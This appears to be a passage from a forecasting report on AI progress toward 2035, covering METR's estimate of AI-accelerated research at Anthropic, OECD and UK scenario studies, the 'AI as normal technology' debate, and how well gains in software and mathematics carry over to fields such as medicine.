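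Estimates of the speedup depend on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks. The figure is 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, since Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4, using a different method. He argues that Claude Mythos got a one-time jump in ability from a much larger training run than its predecessors had. Todd had made a similar point about Mythos, whose price suggested a model about five times as large. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were the main evidence METR could publish, not the main reason for its conclusion.

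A factor of 1.4 seems too low, because METR saw much more of the evidence than its critics did and most of its alternative analyses gave a result near two. But the public evidence alone doesn't settle the question, and all of it concerns well-specified tasks at one company.

### What caused the speedup?

If AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates, it has probably made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive, because their work is only one of the inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

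1. Physical compute kept growing at about its old rate, so algorithmic efficiency had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the necessary increase in labor may be about tenfold.

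Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match striking, but according to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that a fourfold increase in the speed of labor would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

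The second step in Cotra's argument assumes that only labor increased, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes. He uses a formula from the same Redwood Research analyst, Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, their company has a strong reason to supply more compute for testing them. If labor and research compute both grow tenfold, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting speedup in software progress and compute for 45%. Applying labor's 55% to METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since experiments use separate computing time.

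Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, points to inference compute, which METR's finding does not cover. Running models to write code, design experiments and produce training data takes inference compute, and every leading company has expanded it enormously since the baseline period.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas put more weight on money. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes their evidence that progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On this account, companies have progressed faster largely by spending more, and they still have to keep raising their budgets even with AI's help.

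These explanations overlap, because a company wouldn't buy so much research compute if AI weren't producing more ideas to test, but they imply different forecasts for 2035 once growth in compute slows. If AI's labor is enough to sustain the faster pace, a power shortage around 2030 may have little effect. If the pace depends on ever more research compute, the same shortage would slow both hardware and software progress. Tadepalli's argument is persuasive on this point, although only Anthropic knows how much its research compute has grown.

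### Why a forecast short of AGI needs limited feedback

Even a constant twofold speedup would challenge the forecast that AI will fall short of general intelligence in 2035. Rodriguez uses Anthropic's Claude to illustrate two years of progress at the old pace. In late 2023 it was a chatbot that couldn't view photos or search the internet, and by late 2025 it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app. At twice that pace, the nine years to the end of 2035 would contain nine advances of that size.

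A speedup that compounds would leave even less time. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI sooner. Whether each cycle is shorter than the last depends on how much faster research becomes and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

If a company with a fixed amount of compute doubles its software efficiency in six months, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Experiments still compete for compute, so by Greenblatt's formula research becomes only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If each doubling needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 4.9 months and the one after about four. In theory, the company would complete an unlimited number of further doublings in less than three years. If each doubling instead needs twice as much research, the next takes 8.2 months and the one after more than 11. The company would then complete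 only five more doublings in nine years, compared with 13 at the historical rate of one every eight months.

The evidence on which case applies is thin. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating, but METR's report six weeks later undermined that claim. Forecasters had underestimated the feedback before. In METR's 2025 study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple from its earlier pace by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Anthropic's test scores are a different measure, but a doubling at one company by 2026 makes both estimates look low.

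The forecast that AI will fall short of AGI is compatible with what Hyperdimensional calls weak recursion, in which AI is one important input to making better AI, much as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. The forecast is much harder to reconcile with strong recursion, in which AI plans and builds its own successor. Developers would use a system that was brilliant at AI research to work on its weaknesses in other areas, although in principle those weaknesses could remain.

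So the forecaster has to expect something to limit the feedback. The difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them, research might run short of compute, or the missing abilities might depend on slow experiments in the physical world. METR looked for bottlenecks only 12 months ahead, so its work doesn't rule out limits that would appear around 2030, when power and money are likely to slow the growth of compute.

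## How do scenario studies project capabilities without predicting AGI?

A scenario study describes several possible futures in detail, usually without giving their probabilities. It can avoid predicting when AGI will arrive by describing how good AI might become at each of several abilities and how much people would rely on it. Two official studies of AI in 2030 do this, one for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, and one by the British government. Both include systems that work largely on their own without matching people at everything. The slower scenarios in both studies underestimated how soon AI would handle long software tasks.

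### How to build a scenario

Scenario writers choose the uncertainties that matter most, set contrasting outcomes for each, and combine the outcomes into a few coherent futures. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how its staff did this for an earlier set in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. They picked five uncertainties about AI: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that seemed implausible, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and these appeared in the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in April 2025.

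The number of scenarios in a study doesn't show how likely each one is, because authors choose scenarios for contrast. *The future of AI*, by the think tank CFG, presents five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them partly to provoke thought, so having five doesn't mean each has a 20% chance.

A set of scenarios without probabilities is also almost impossible to refute, since nearly any outcome falls somewhere between a plateau and superintelligence. This hardly matters to a government testing whether a policy would still work in different futures, but a forecaster needs claims that can be checked and has to look for them in the details of each scenario.

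### Nine abilities, four scenarios

For the OECD study *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research available up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts and extended past trends. They scored AI in each scenario on the OECD's nine capability indicators, which run from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human-level.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls, 2030 | Slows, 2030 | Continues, 2030 | Accelerates, 2030 |
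|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

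Metacognition is the ability to check one's own reasoning, judge how confident to be and pick out the relevant information. Social interaction includes reading social cues, remembering people and keeping a consistent identity. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in a natural environment, which draws on most of the other abilities.

If progress stalls, the AI of 2030 resembles that of 2025, and people still have to give it detailed instructions and check the results. Hobbs and colleagues compare this stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for jobs that take hours or days, but people define the tasks and review important decisions. If progress continues, AI can do many month-long professional jobs on a computer, with people setting only the direction and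 limits. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities and can revise its own strategic goals.

Whole-number scores hide some of the differences. When progress slows, creativity, memory and vision improve by less than one level, so their scores don't change. A single score can also hide a serious weakness. In late 2024, AI scored 3 for knowledge, learning and memory although it could barely learn anything after training. It scored that high because it was very good at finding and using stored information, which the indicator also covers. The ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring storage and retrieval separately.

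The four main scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues relax this assumption in eight variants. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of Progress Continues, AI scores 4 for creativity and metacognition but only 3 for memory, which limits social interaction to 2 and problem solving to 3. It can complete jobs with many steps but tends to fail when it has to learn and remember something along the way. "Digital-Only AI" keeps the high cognitive scores of Progress Continues but scores 3 for vision and 2 for both physical indicators.

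AGI appears only in a variant of the Progress Accelerates scenario, where AI scores 5 on all nine indicators. This standard is stricter than the usual definitions of AGI, which leave out physical work. By those definitions, AI would already be at or very near AGI in the main Progress Accelerates scenario, where it scores 5 on everything except the two physical indicators.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities, but the experts they interviewed expected AI by 2030 to be at about the level of the slowing and continuing scenarios. These experts had little confidence in their answers, and all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

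### Four hours, already passed

Hobbs and colleagues also assign a task length to each scenario, using METR's 50% time horizons. For software, they start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

| Scenario | Assumed growth | Software task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 48 hours |
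| Continues | Doubling every seven months | 576 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than 730 hours |

The paper gives the middle two as "2 days" and "24 days", but it counts a day as 24 hours of work. The 24 days are therefore more than three months of full-time work, three times as much as 24 ordinary working days.

AI passed the Stalls figure almost immediately. The OECD published the study in February 2026, and METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours. If their horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass the Slows figure around February 2027 and the Continues figure in spring 2028. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would pass the Continues figure in mid-2029, a year early. METR has changed its tasks since Hobbs and colleagues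 took their starting point, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

AI has improved at mathematics at least as fast. Hobbs and colleagues reported that AI solved 20% of FrontierMath benchmark problems in 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026.

Progress could still stall, but from a much higher level. A pessimistic scenario for 2030 should now start from the systems of December 2026 and keep the reasons Hobbs and colleagues give for a plateau, such as limits on data or a collapse in investment.

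These figures are a weaker guide to other kinds of work, where trends vary widely. The length of drive that a Tesla could manage without help was doubling every 20 months, which would bring it to one day by 2030 if progress continues. The length of task that AI could complete when using a computer to achieve a specific goal started at under two minutes and was doubling every four months, which would bring it to more than a month by 2030. That projection requires about 15 consecutive doublings, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that they had less data for tasks outside software.

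### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science updated its scenarios in June 2026. It separated the effect on jobs from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scores are relative to what seems plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than today's. Unlike the OECD, the office includes no scenario in which progress stalls.

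| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

At capability 1, AI outperforms experts in fields such as software and cybersecurity, where it completes jobs that would take an experienced person days. It still needs occasional human intervention and has trouble retaining skills it learns on the job. At capability 3, it matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including jobs that take a month or longer. At capability 5, it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

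Someone could correctly forecast the AI capabilities of 2030 and still be badly wrong about the economy, because the same AI can lead to very different societies. The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have identical capability scores. In the first, laws, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, and unemployment stays stable. In the second, firms automate most of the roles they can, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones.

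The Government Office for Science's scenario study avoids predicting AGI partly by leaving the word out of its scenarios. The office advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before reaching it. But the study's glossary defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks, and AI meets that definition in three of the five scenarios, including the two middle ones. An annex gives a much stricter definition, which it attributes to Morris and colleagues, that covers any cognitive task a human can do.

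The lowest capability level is also becoming outdated, at least in software. A horizon of 27 hours is more than three working days, so by November 2026 AI could already complete about half of the jobs of the kind that the office describes for 2030. In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. Even if the horizon doubled every seven months until then, it would reach about 320 hours, or eight working weeks. Software progress would have to slow almost immediately for AI to be limited to jobs of a few days in 2030.

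The slow scenarios could still be right that AI in 2030 will be weak at setting goals, negotiating and building relationships, because a software benchmark doesn't measure those abilities.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a single view of the future that depends even less on an AGI threshold. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal despite their enormous effects. They expect AI to transform society too, but over decades, and they reject utopian and dystopian views that treat it like a separate species.

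*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes several steps between a laboratory result and a changed economy. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate these steps with programming. Researchers invent language models, companies turn them into products such as AI code editors, and individuals start to make simple apps with those products. Much later, organizations and habits adapt, perhaps to software made to order for each person. Each step takes time, and a better model directly speeds up only the first. Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

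If so, no particular level of capability should produce a sudden change, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone*, a follow-up from May 2025. The second part of *AI as Normal Technology* describes how people and advanced AI might divide work. It assumes that AI is not superintelligent, a concept Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as usually defined. They call this a scenario and decline to look beyond it.

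The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. *Lab vs. Life* traces the dispute to a disagreement about where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, the project's detailed scenario, superintelligence emerges inside a laboratory in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers need feedback from real use, so slow adoption also slows further progress.

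METR's findings about Anthropic favor the laboratory picture, at least for research on AI itself. Progress there sped up even though most businesses had not reorganized. It is less clear that the same would be true of medicine or construction, because a developer can't test a treatment or a building method entirely on its own computers.

Individuals have adopted AI very quickly and organizations much more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. According to the Government Office for Science, ChatGPT's weekly users doubled every seven months after passing 100 million and reached 800 million in October 2025, growing over four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions did at the same stage. But in 2026 only about a quarter of British firms used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. Three or four years of data is too little to test Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though,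 because they predict change over decades.

Other critics object to the label. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that the view seems to allow for AI that gradually comes to resemble AGI and replaces people in much of their work, which would be odd to call "normal" even if it took decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), by the blogger oliviahelens, similarly argues that change can be slow and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought, and disputes the essay's adoption figures.

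Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their position, which they clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025. They say their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, because the chain from capability to impact is long. They also say that compromise with *AI 2027* is difficult because the two sides disagree about how technology changes society. They plan to expand the essay into a book.

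This clarification makes the view harder to use as a forecast of capability. If the view would still hold with self-improving AI, it is compatible with 2035 systems that are well short of AGI and with systems that are beyond it. Forecasters can instead use the view as a warning that a system may pass a demanding test years before most organizations rely on it.

### Which scenarios contain the 2035 system?

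In the OECD study, the Progress Continues scenario comes closest to describing an autonomous problem-solver short of general intelligence. Its AI works with high autonomy toward an objective that people set, and handles text, images and some physical tasks, but scores below human level on every indicator. In the scenario where progress slows, people still have to scope tasks and review decisions, so the AI isn't autonomous enough to match. Forgetful AI closely resembles the amnesiac system from the start of the report, though its scores are lower.

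A highly autonomous system that was still below average at many cognitive tasks would score about 2 for capability in the British study, but none of the study's five scenarios has that score. An AI at 1 needs too much help to fit the description, and one at 3 already counts as AGI under the office's own glossary.

Under LEAP's stricter definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals, so an AI that only matched an average person at most tasks would fall far short. By that standard, the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both describe systems short of AGI, though such systems could do much of the economy's remote work.

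### From 2030 to 2035

Neither study gives a score for 2035. The British one includes an "Outlook to 2040" for each scenario, mostly about growth, jobs and geopolitics. Where these outlooks mention capability, they allow for a sudden jump. After the Slow Burn scenario, researchers might find a new type of model without the current limits. In Transformation Economy, fully automated AI research could quickly produce systems that vastly outperform experts. So a scenario that ends short of AGI in 2030 doesn't imply that AI will still be short of it in 2035.

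Hobbs and colleagues calculate that, without any acceleration, AI would reach the level of the Progress Accelerates scenario by 2037. It could do so in 2034 if each doubling of its time horizon came 3% faster than the last, and in 2027 if each came 30% faster. These dates seem to assume about 20 doublings from GPT-5's horizon, to more than a thousand working years, but Hobbs and colleagues trust the measure only up to one month. The dates mainly show how much a small change in the rate of growth matters.

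To extend a scenario to 2035, a forecaster has to decide how the pace of progress changes after 2030. Suppose AI reaches the 576-hour time horizon of the Progress Continues scenario in mid-2030. If the horizon then doubled once more and stopped, it would be about seven working months at the end of 2035. If the doubling time, seven months until then, grew by 30% with each further doubling, the horizon would reach about six working years. If the doubling time stayed at seven months, it would reach about 200 working years. Only the first path clearly leaves AI short of general intelligence. Power and money are likely to restrict the growth of compute around 2030, which gives a forecaster some reason to expect slower progress after that, unless AI's own research makes up for it.

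Forecasters also need to explain weaknesses. Forgetful AI is believable in 2030 because developers might not solve the memory problem in the next few years. By the end of 2035, they would have had more than five additional years and better AI to help them, so a forecaster should explain why the problem would still be unsolved. The same applies to physical skills in Digital-Only AI, although slow and expensive data collection is a more obvious reason there.

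The British scenarios also leave out any intervention by the UK government, because officials use them to test interventions. Between 2030 and 2035, other governments would have more time to act, and firms would continue adopting AI and reorganizing around it. People might therefore give AI much more autonomy in 2035 even if its capabilities stopped improving in 2030.

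## Does progress in software and mathematics carry over to other fields?

Most of the data behind AI forecasts come from software, but a system that solves problems in many fields would also have to manage people, treat patients and settle disputes. A forecaster who extends software trends to such a system needs a reason to think that other fields will follow. Recent progress has two main explanations. One is that models have a general ability, and improving it raises all their scores together. The other is that companies train models on verifiable tasks, whose results a program or person can check quickly and objectively, and this raises some scores much more than others. The evidence suggests that progress carries over well between subjects when somebody can check the answers, and less reliably to work that depends on judgment.

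### What each explanation predicts

The general-ability explanation is that large models first learn to predict text on almost every subject, so a better model is better at law as well as programming. Skills such as breaking a problem into steps or noticing a mistake are also useful in every field. On this view, AI is merely behind in the fields where it is weak, and it will improve in them at about the same rate as it did in software.

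The verifiable-task explanation is based on how reinforcement learning works. This training rewards a model's successful attempts, so it needs a way to tell which ones succeeded. It suits code, which can be tested in seconds, and mathematics problems with known answers. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) described major advances from this kind of training where answers are easy to verify. Between January and October 2025, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark and from 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields. These gains came largely without bigger training runs.

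Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vaguely defined or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. If it takes three years to learn whether each choice was right, a developer who starts now will see only three rounds of results by the end of 2035.

The two explanations differ most in the growth rates they predict. Suppose AI's time horizon in some field is about 16 minutes, a hundredth of the 27 hours it has reached in software. If that horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach 27 hours in autumn 2030, but if it doubles every 20 months, it won't do so until the end of 2037. A field that starts this far behind can therefore reach software's current level by 2035 only if it improves quickly.

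If the verifiable-task explanation is right, it is easier to imagine an autonomous problem-solver that falls short of general intelligence. It would outperform experts at work with checkable results but fall short of AGI because it would be mediocre at much other work. If general ability explains most progress, a system that falls short of AGI in 2035 would probably be weaker at everything, which would require progress as a whole to slow.

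### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The main evidence for a general ability is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this pattern into one number per model. Epoch AI borrowed the method from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale:

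expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope (α) of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 73%, and one at 160 would score 88%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, these models would score 12%, 27% and 50%. Epoch AI starts with the observed scores and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

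Epoch AI's index links 41 benchmarks without requiring every model to be tested on all of them. If one model has been tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare all three benchmarks. The index can therefore compare an early model with a recent one, even though the recent model gets nearly everything right on the benchmarks used to test the early one.

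The index also predicts models' time horizons, which METR measures separately. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If one number can predict both exam scores and the length of programming jobs a model can complete, the benchmarks probably have something in common. But Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies a model's capabilities.

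### What correlated scores do and don't show

Correlation between benchmark scores doesn't prove that improving one ability improves the others. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both grow with age. Similarly, newer AI models have had more computing power, data and training of every kind than older ones. Their scores on different benchmarks would rise together even if developers had produced each gain separately, for example by using law exercises to raise law scores.

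The index mixes models of many ages and sizes, so its overall trend can't show whether progress in mathematics carries over to other fields. A better test would be to train a model only on mathematics and measure what else improves. Comparing models of the same age and size would also help, because it would show whether those that are better at mathematics are also better at law.

Models with the same index value can have very different strengths. Suppose one model scores 88% on a mathematics test and 50% on an equally difficult vision test, while another has the opposite scores. If the two tests have the same slope, both models get the same index value, but only the second could be trusted to read an engineering drawing.

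The index also covers only what benchmarks test, so an ability that no benchmark tests could stay the same for years without lowering any score. When METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate how much the company had sped up, it warned, according to Infobae, that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement.

The choice of benchmarks adds another bias, making progress look more even across fields than it is. METR says that it and most other benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. Fields where nobody expects progress soon therefore get fewer tests.

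The separate scores on the ten-ability test don't fit either explanation neatly. Hearing improved greatly from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and training on mathematics and code probably didn't cause that. But three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all, and all ten should have improved if one general ability had raised every score.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025 METR checked whether the growth in time horizons it had measured in software also appeared in other fields. It estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks that had public AI scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark gave only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does in software, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut gave results within a factor of two of its usual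 estimates, and mostly within 25%.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon, early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

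METR saw no slowdown in any field where it could measure a trend. Contest mathematics was among the fastest, doubling about every three months.

Computer use fits the general-ability explanation well. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or nearly two years at a doubling time of four months, and METR put the lag at about two years. Part of the problem may have been inaccurate mouse clicks, which reportedly caused 75% of failures on one of the benchmarks. But programs can check many computer-use tasks automatically, so the verifiable-task explanation would also predict fast progress there.

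Self-driving improved much more slowly, but this is weak evidence against transfer. Tesla's driving software is a separate system from the language models that write code, so we shouldn't expect a better programming model to improve it. A fairer test would measure the same model's performance in both fields.

The time a task takes people doesn't always predict how hard it is for AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its score would stay above 50% for videos up to about 1,000 minutes long, but that length is a poor measure of how much work it could do. More expensive freelance programming jobs presumably take longer, yet on a benchmark of such jobs, price didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 model would succeed. Forecasts of AI ability measured in hours of human work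 may therefore be of little use in fields where longer tasks aren't reliably harder.

Some of the human completion times were also rough estimates. For contest mathematics, a METR researcher who had taken the exam four times estimated how long each question should take. Such errors make the individual doubling times uncertain, but they can't easily explain why AI improved so fast in several fields at once.

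METR points out that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Nearly all the benchmark tasks cost little to run and score, so developers can train models on similar ones. METR doesn't know whether AI's performance on real work trails its benchmark performance by a constant factor or is improving more slowly.

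### Tasks that need judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added AI research tasks that depend on judgment and are harder to score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

Newsroom America, summarizing coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both could be true if the bar is lower than METR's standard for its own work. METR's ratings are the better guide to progress because they compare models from different years. Models still did worse than people on philosophical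 arguments.

These results count against the strongest version of the verifiable-task explanation, in which AI improves only where a program can check the answer. Models clearly got better at designing evaluations. But a rating change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart the ratings are. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

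Models' weakness at grading arguments, seen in the philosophy result, is also one reason progress on judgment could lag. If models could grade arguments as well as people do, developers could use them as automatic examiners and apply reinforcement learning to work that no ordinary program can check. A poor examiner is dangerous because the model being trained learns whatever the examiner rewards, including confident nonsense. However, this weakness at grading could disappear well before 2035.

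How easily work can be checked doesn't fully explain why AI does better at some tasks within a field than at others. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The agents did worst at writing this code, even though tests can usually show whether it works. The tasks may have differed in length or in how much background knowledge they needed. A single success rate for "AI research" would be a poor guide to how agents perform on any particular task, and the same is probably true of law or engineering.

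### Mathematics

AI has advanced especially fast in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder from December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than it counts for all of 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

On October 6, OpenAI announced that agents using an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems in areas including algebra, geometry, probability and logic (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the solved problems included 90 of the 500 most prominent open problems. OpenAI mostly used the same prompt, and each solution took an average of about three hours' worth of computing.

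This is substantial transfer, because contest problems have known answers and take people minutes or hours, while experts had failed to solve the open problems for years or decades. The same model also worked across several fields of mathematics, whereas human researchers usually specialize.

But the verifiable-task explanation should work best in mathematics. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, and 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with code for such a check. No comparable program can check whether a company should enter a new market.

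Ease of checking doesn't fully explain AI's success, even in mathematics. Counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture by giving a case where it fails, are often easier to check than long proofs. If AI succeeded mainly where checking was easiest, it should produce a larger share of them than humans do. But in Djbinder's analysis of the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

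The agents solved roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems OpenAI gave them, all of which people had failed to solve. That is an impressive result, but OpenAI hasn't published the failures, so outsiders can't tell whether the unsolved problems were concentrated in certain areas or needed a certain kind of reasoning. A forecaster would learn more about uneven abilities from those roughly 3,600 failures than from another hundred successes.

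People also chose the problems. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, says that in his area the best models are at least as good as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student". In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), he describes his role as increasingly that of a conductor. A supervisor usually suggests a doctoral student's first problem, and learning to find good ones takes much longer.

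After OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed the letter. Nobody has a quick test for whether a question is worth asking, so AI's success at solving problems doesn't show that it can direct a research program.

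### Medicine

Medicine tests whether progress carries over to a subject much further from programming. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports on the company's study of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis. The study appeared in *Science* that month. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. The table shows the share of cases each got right.

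| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

MAI-DxO had to choose what information to seek next, which is a more realistic test than answering a question that already contains all the facts. It also outperformed the physicians by a wide margin, so AI's strength at reasoning extends beyond code and proofs.

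MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians shrank from 47 percentage points on the hardest cases to 33 on the more typical ones, because the physicians scored higher on the typical cases and MAI-DxO scored slightly lower. The two sets of cases differ in too many ways to conclude much from the system's small decline, but cases that are difficult for doctors are clearly not always difficult for AI. The comparison with generalists also somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because a hospital would send many of the hardest patients to a specialist.

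Each simulated case, like a contest mathematics problem, has a correct answer that the examiners already know. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can transfer its abilities to new subjects, but much weaker evidence that it can do tasks that have no clear right answer.

A simulated patient is easier to deal with than a real one. Real patients forget when a pain began, leave out how much they drink or describe the same symptom in two different ways. Someone has to examine them and notice when a person who says she is fine looks seriously ill. In a written case, someone has already put the patient's history and the examination findings into words and numbers.

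Medical journals choose unusual cases to publish. Most patients with a headache have nothing dangerous, and their doctor has to decide when to stop looking for a serious cause. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 such patients have a serious illness. A system that catches nine of them but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the others would send about 50 people without a serious illness for further tests. A high score on rare diseases can't show how often a system would raise such false alarms.

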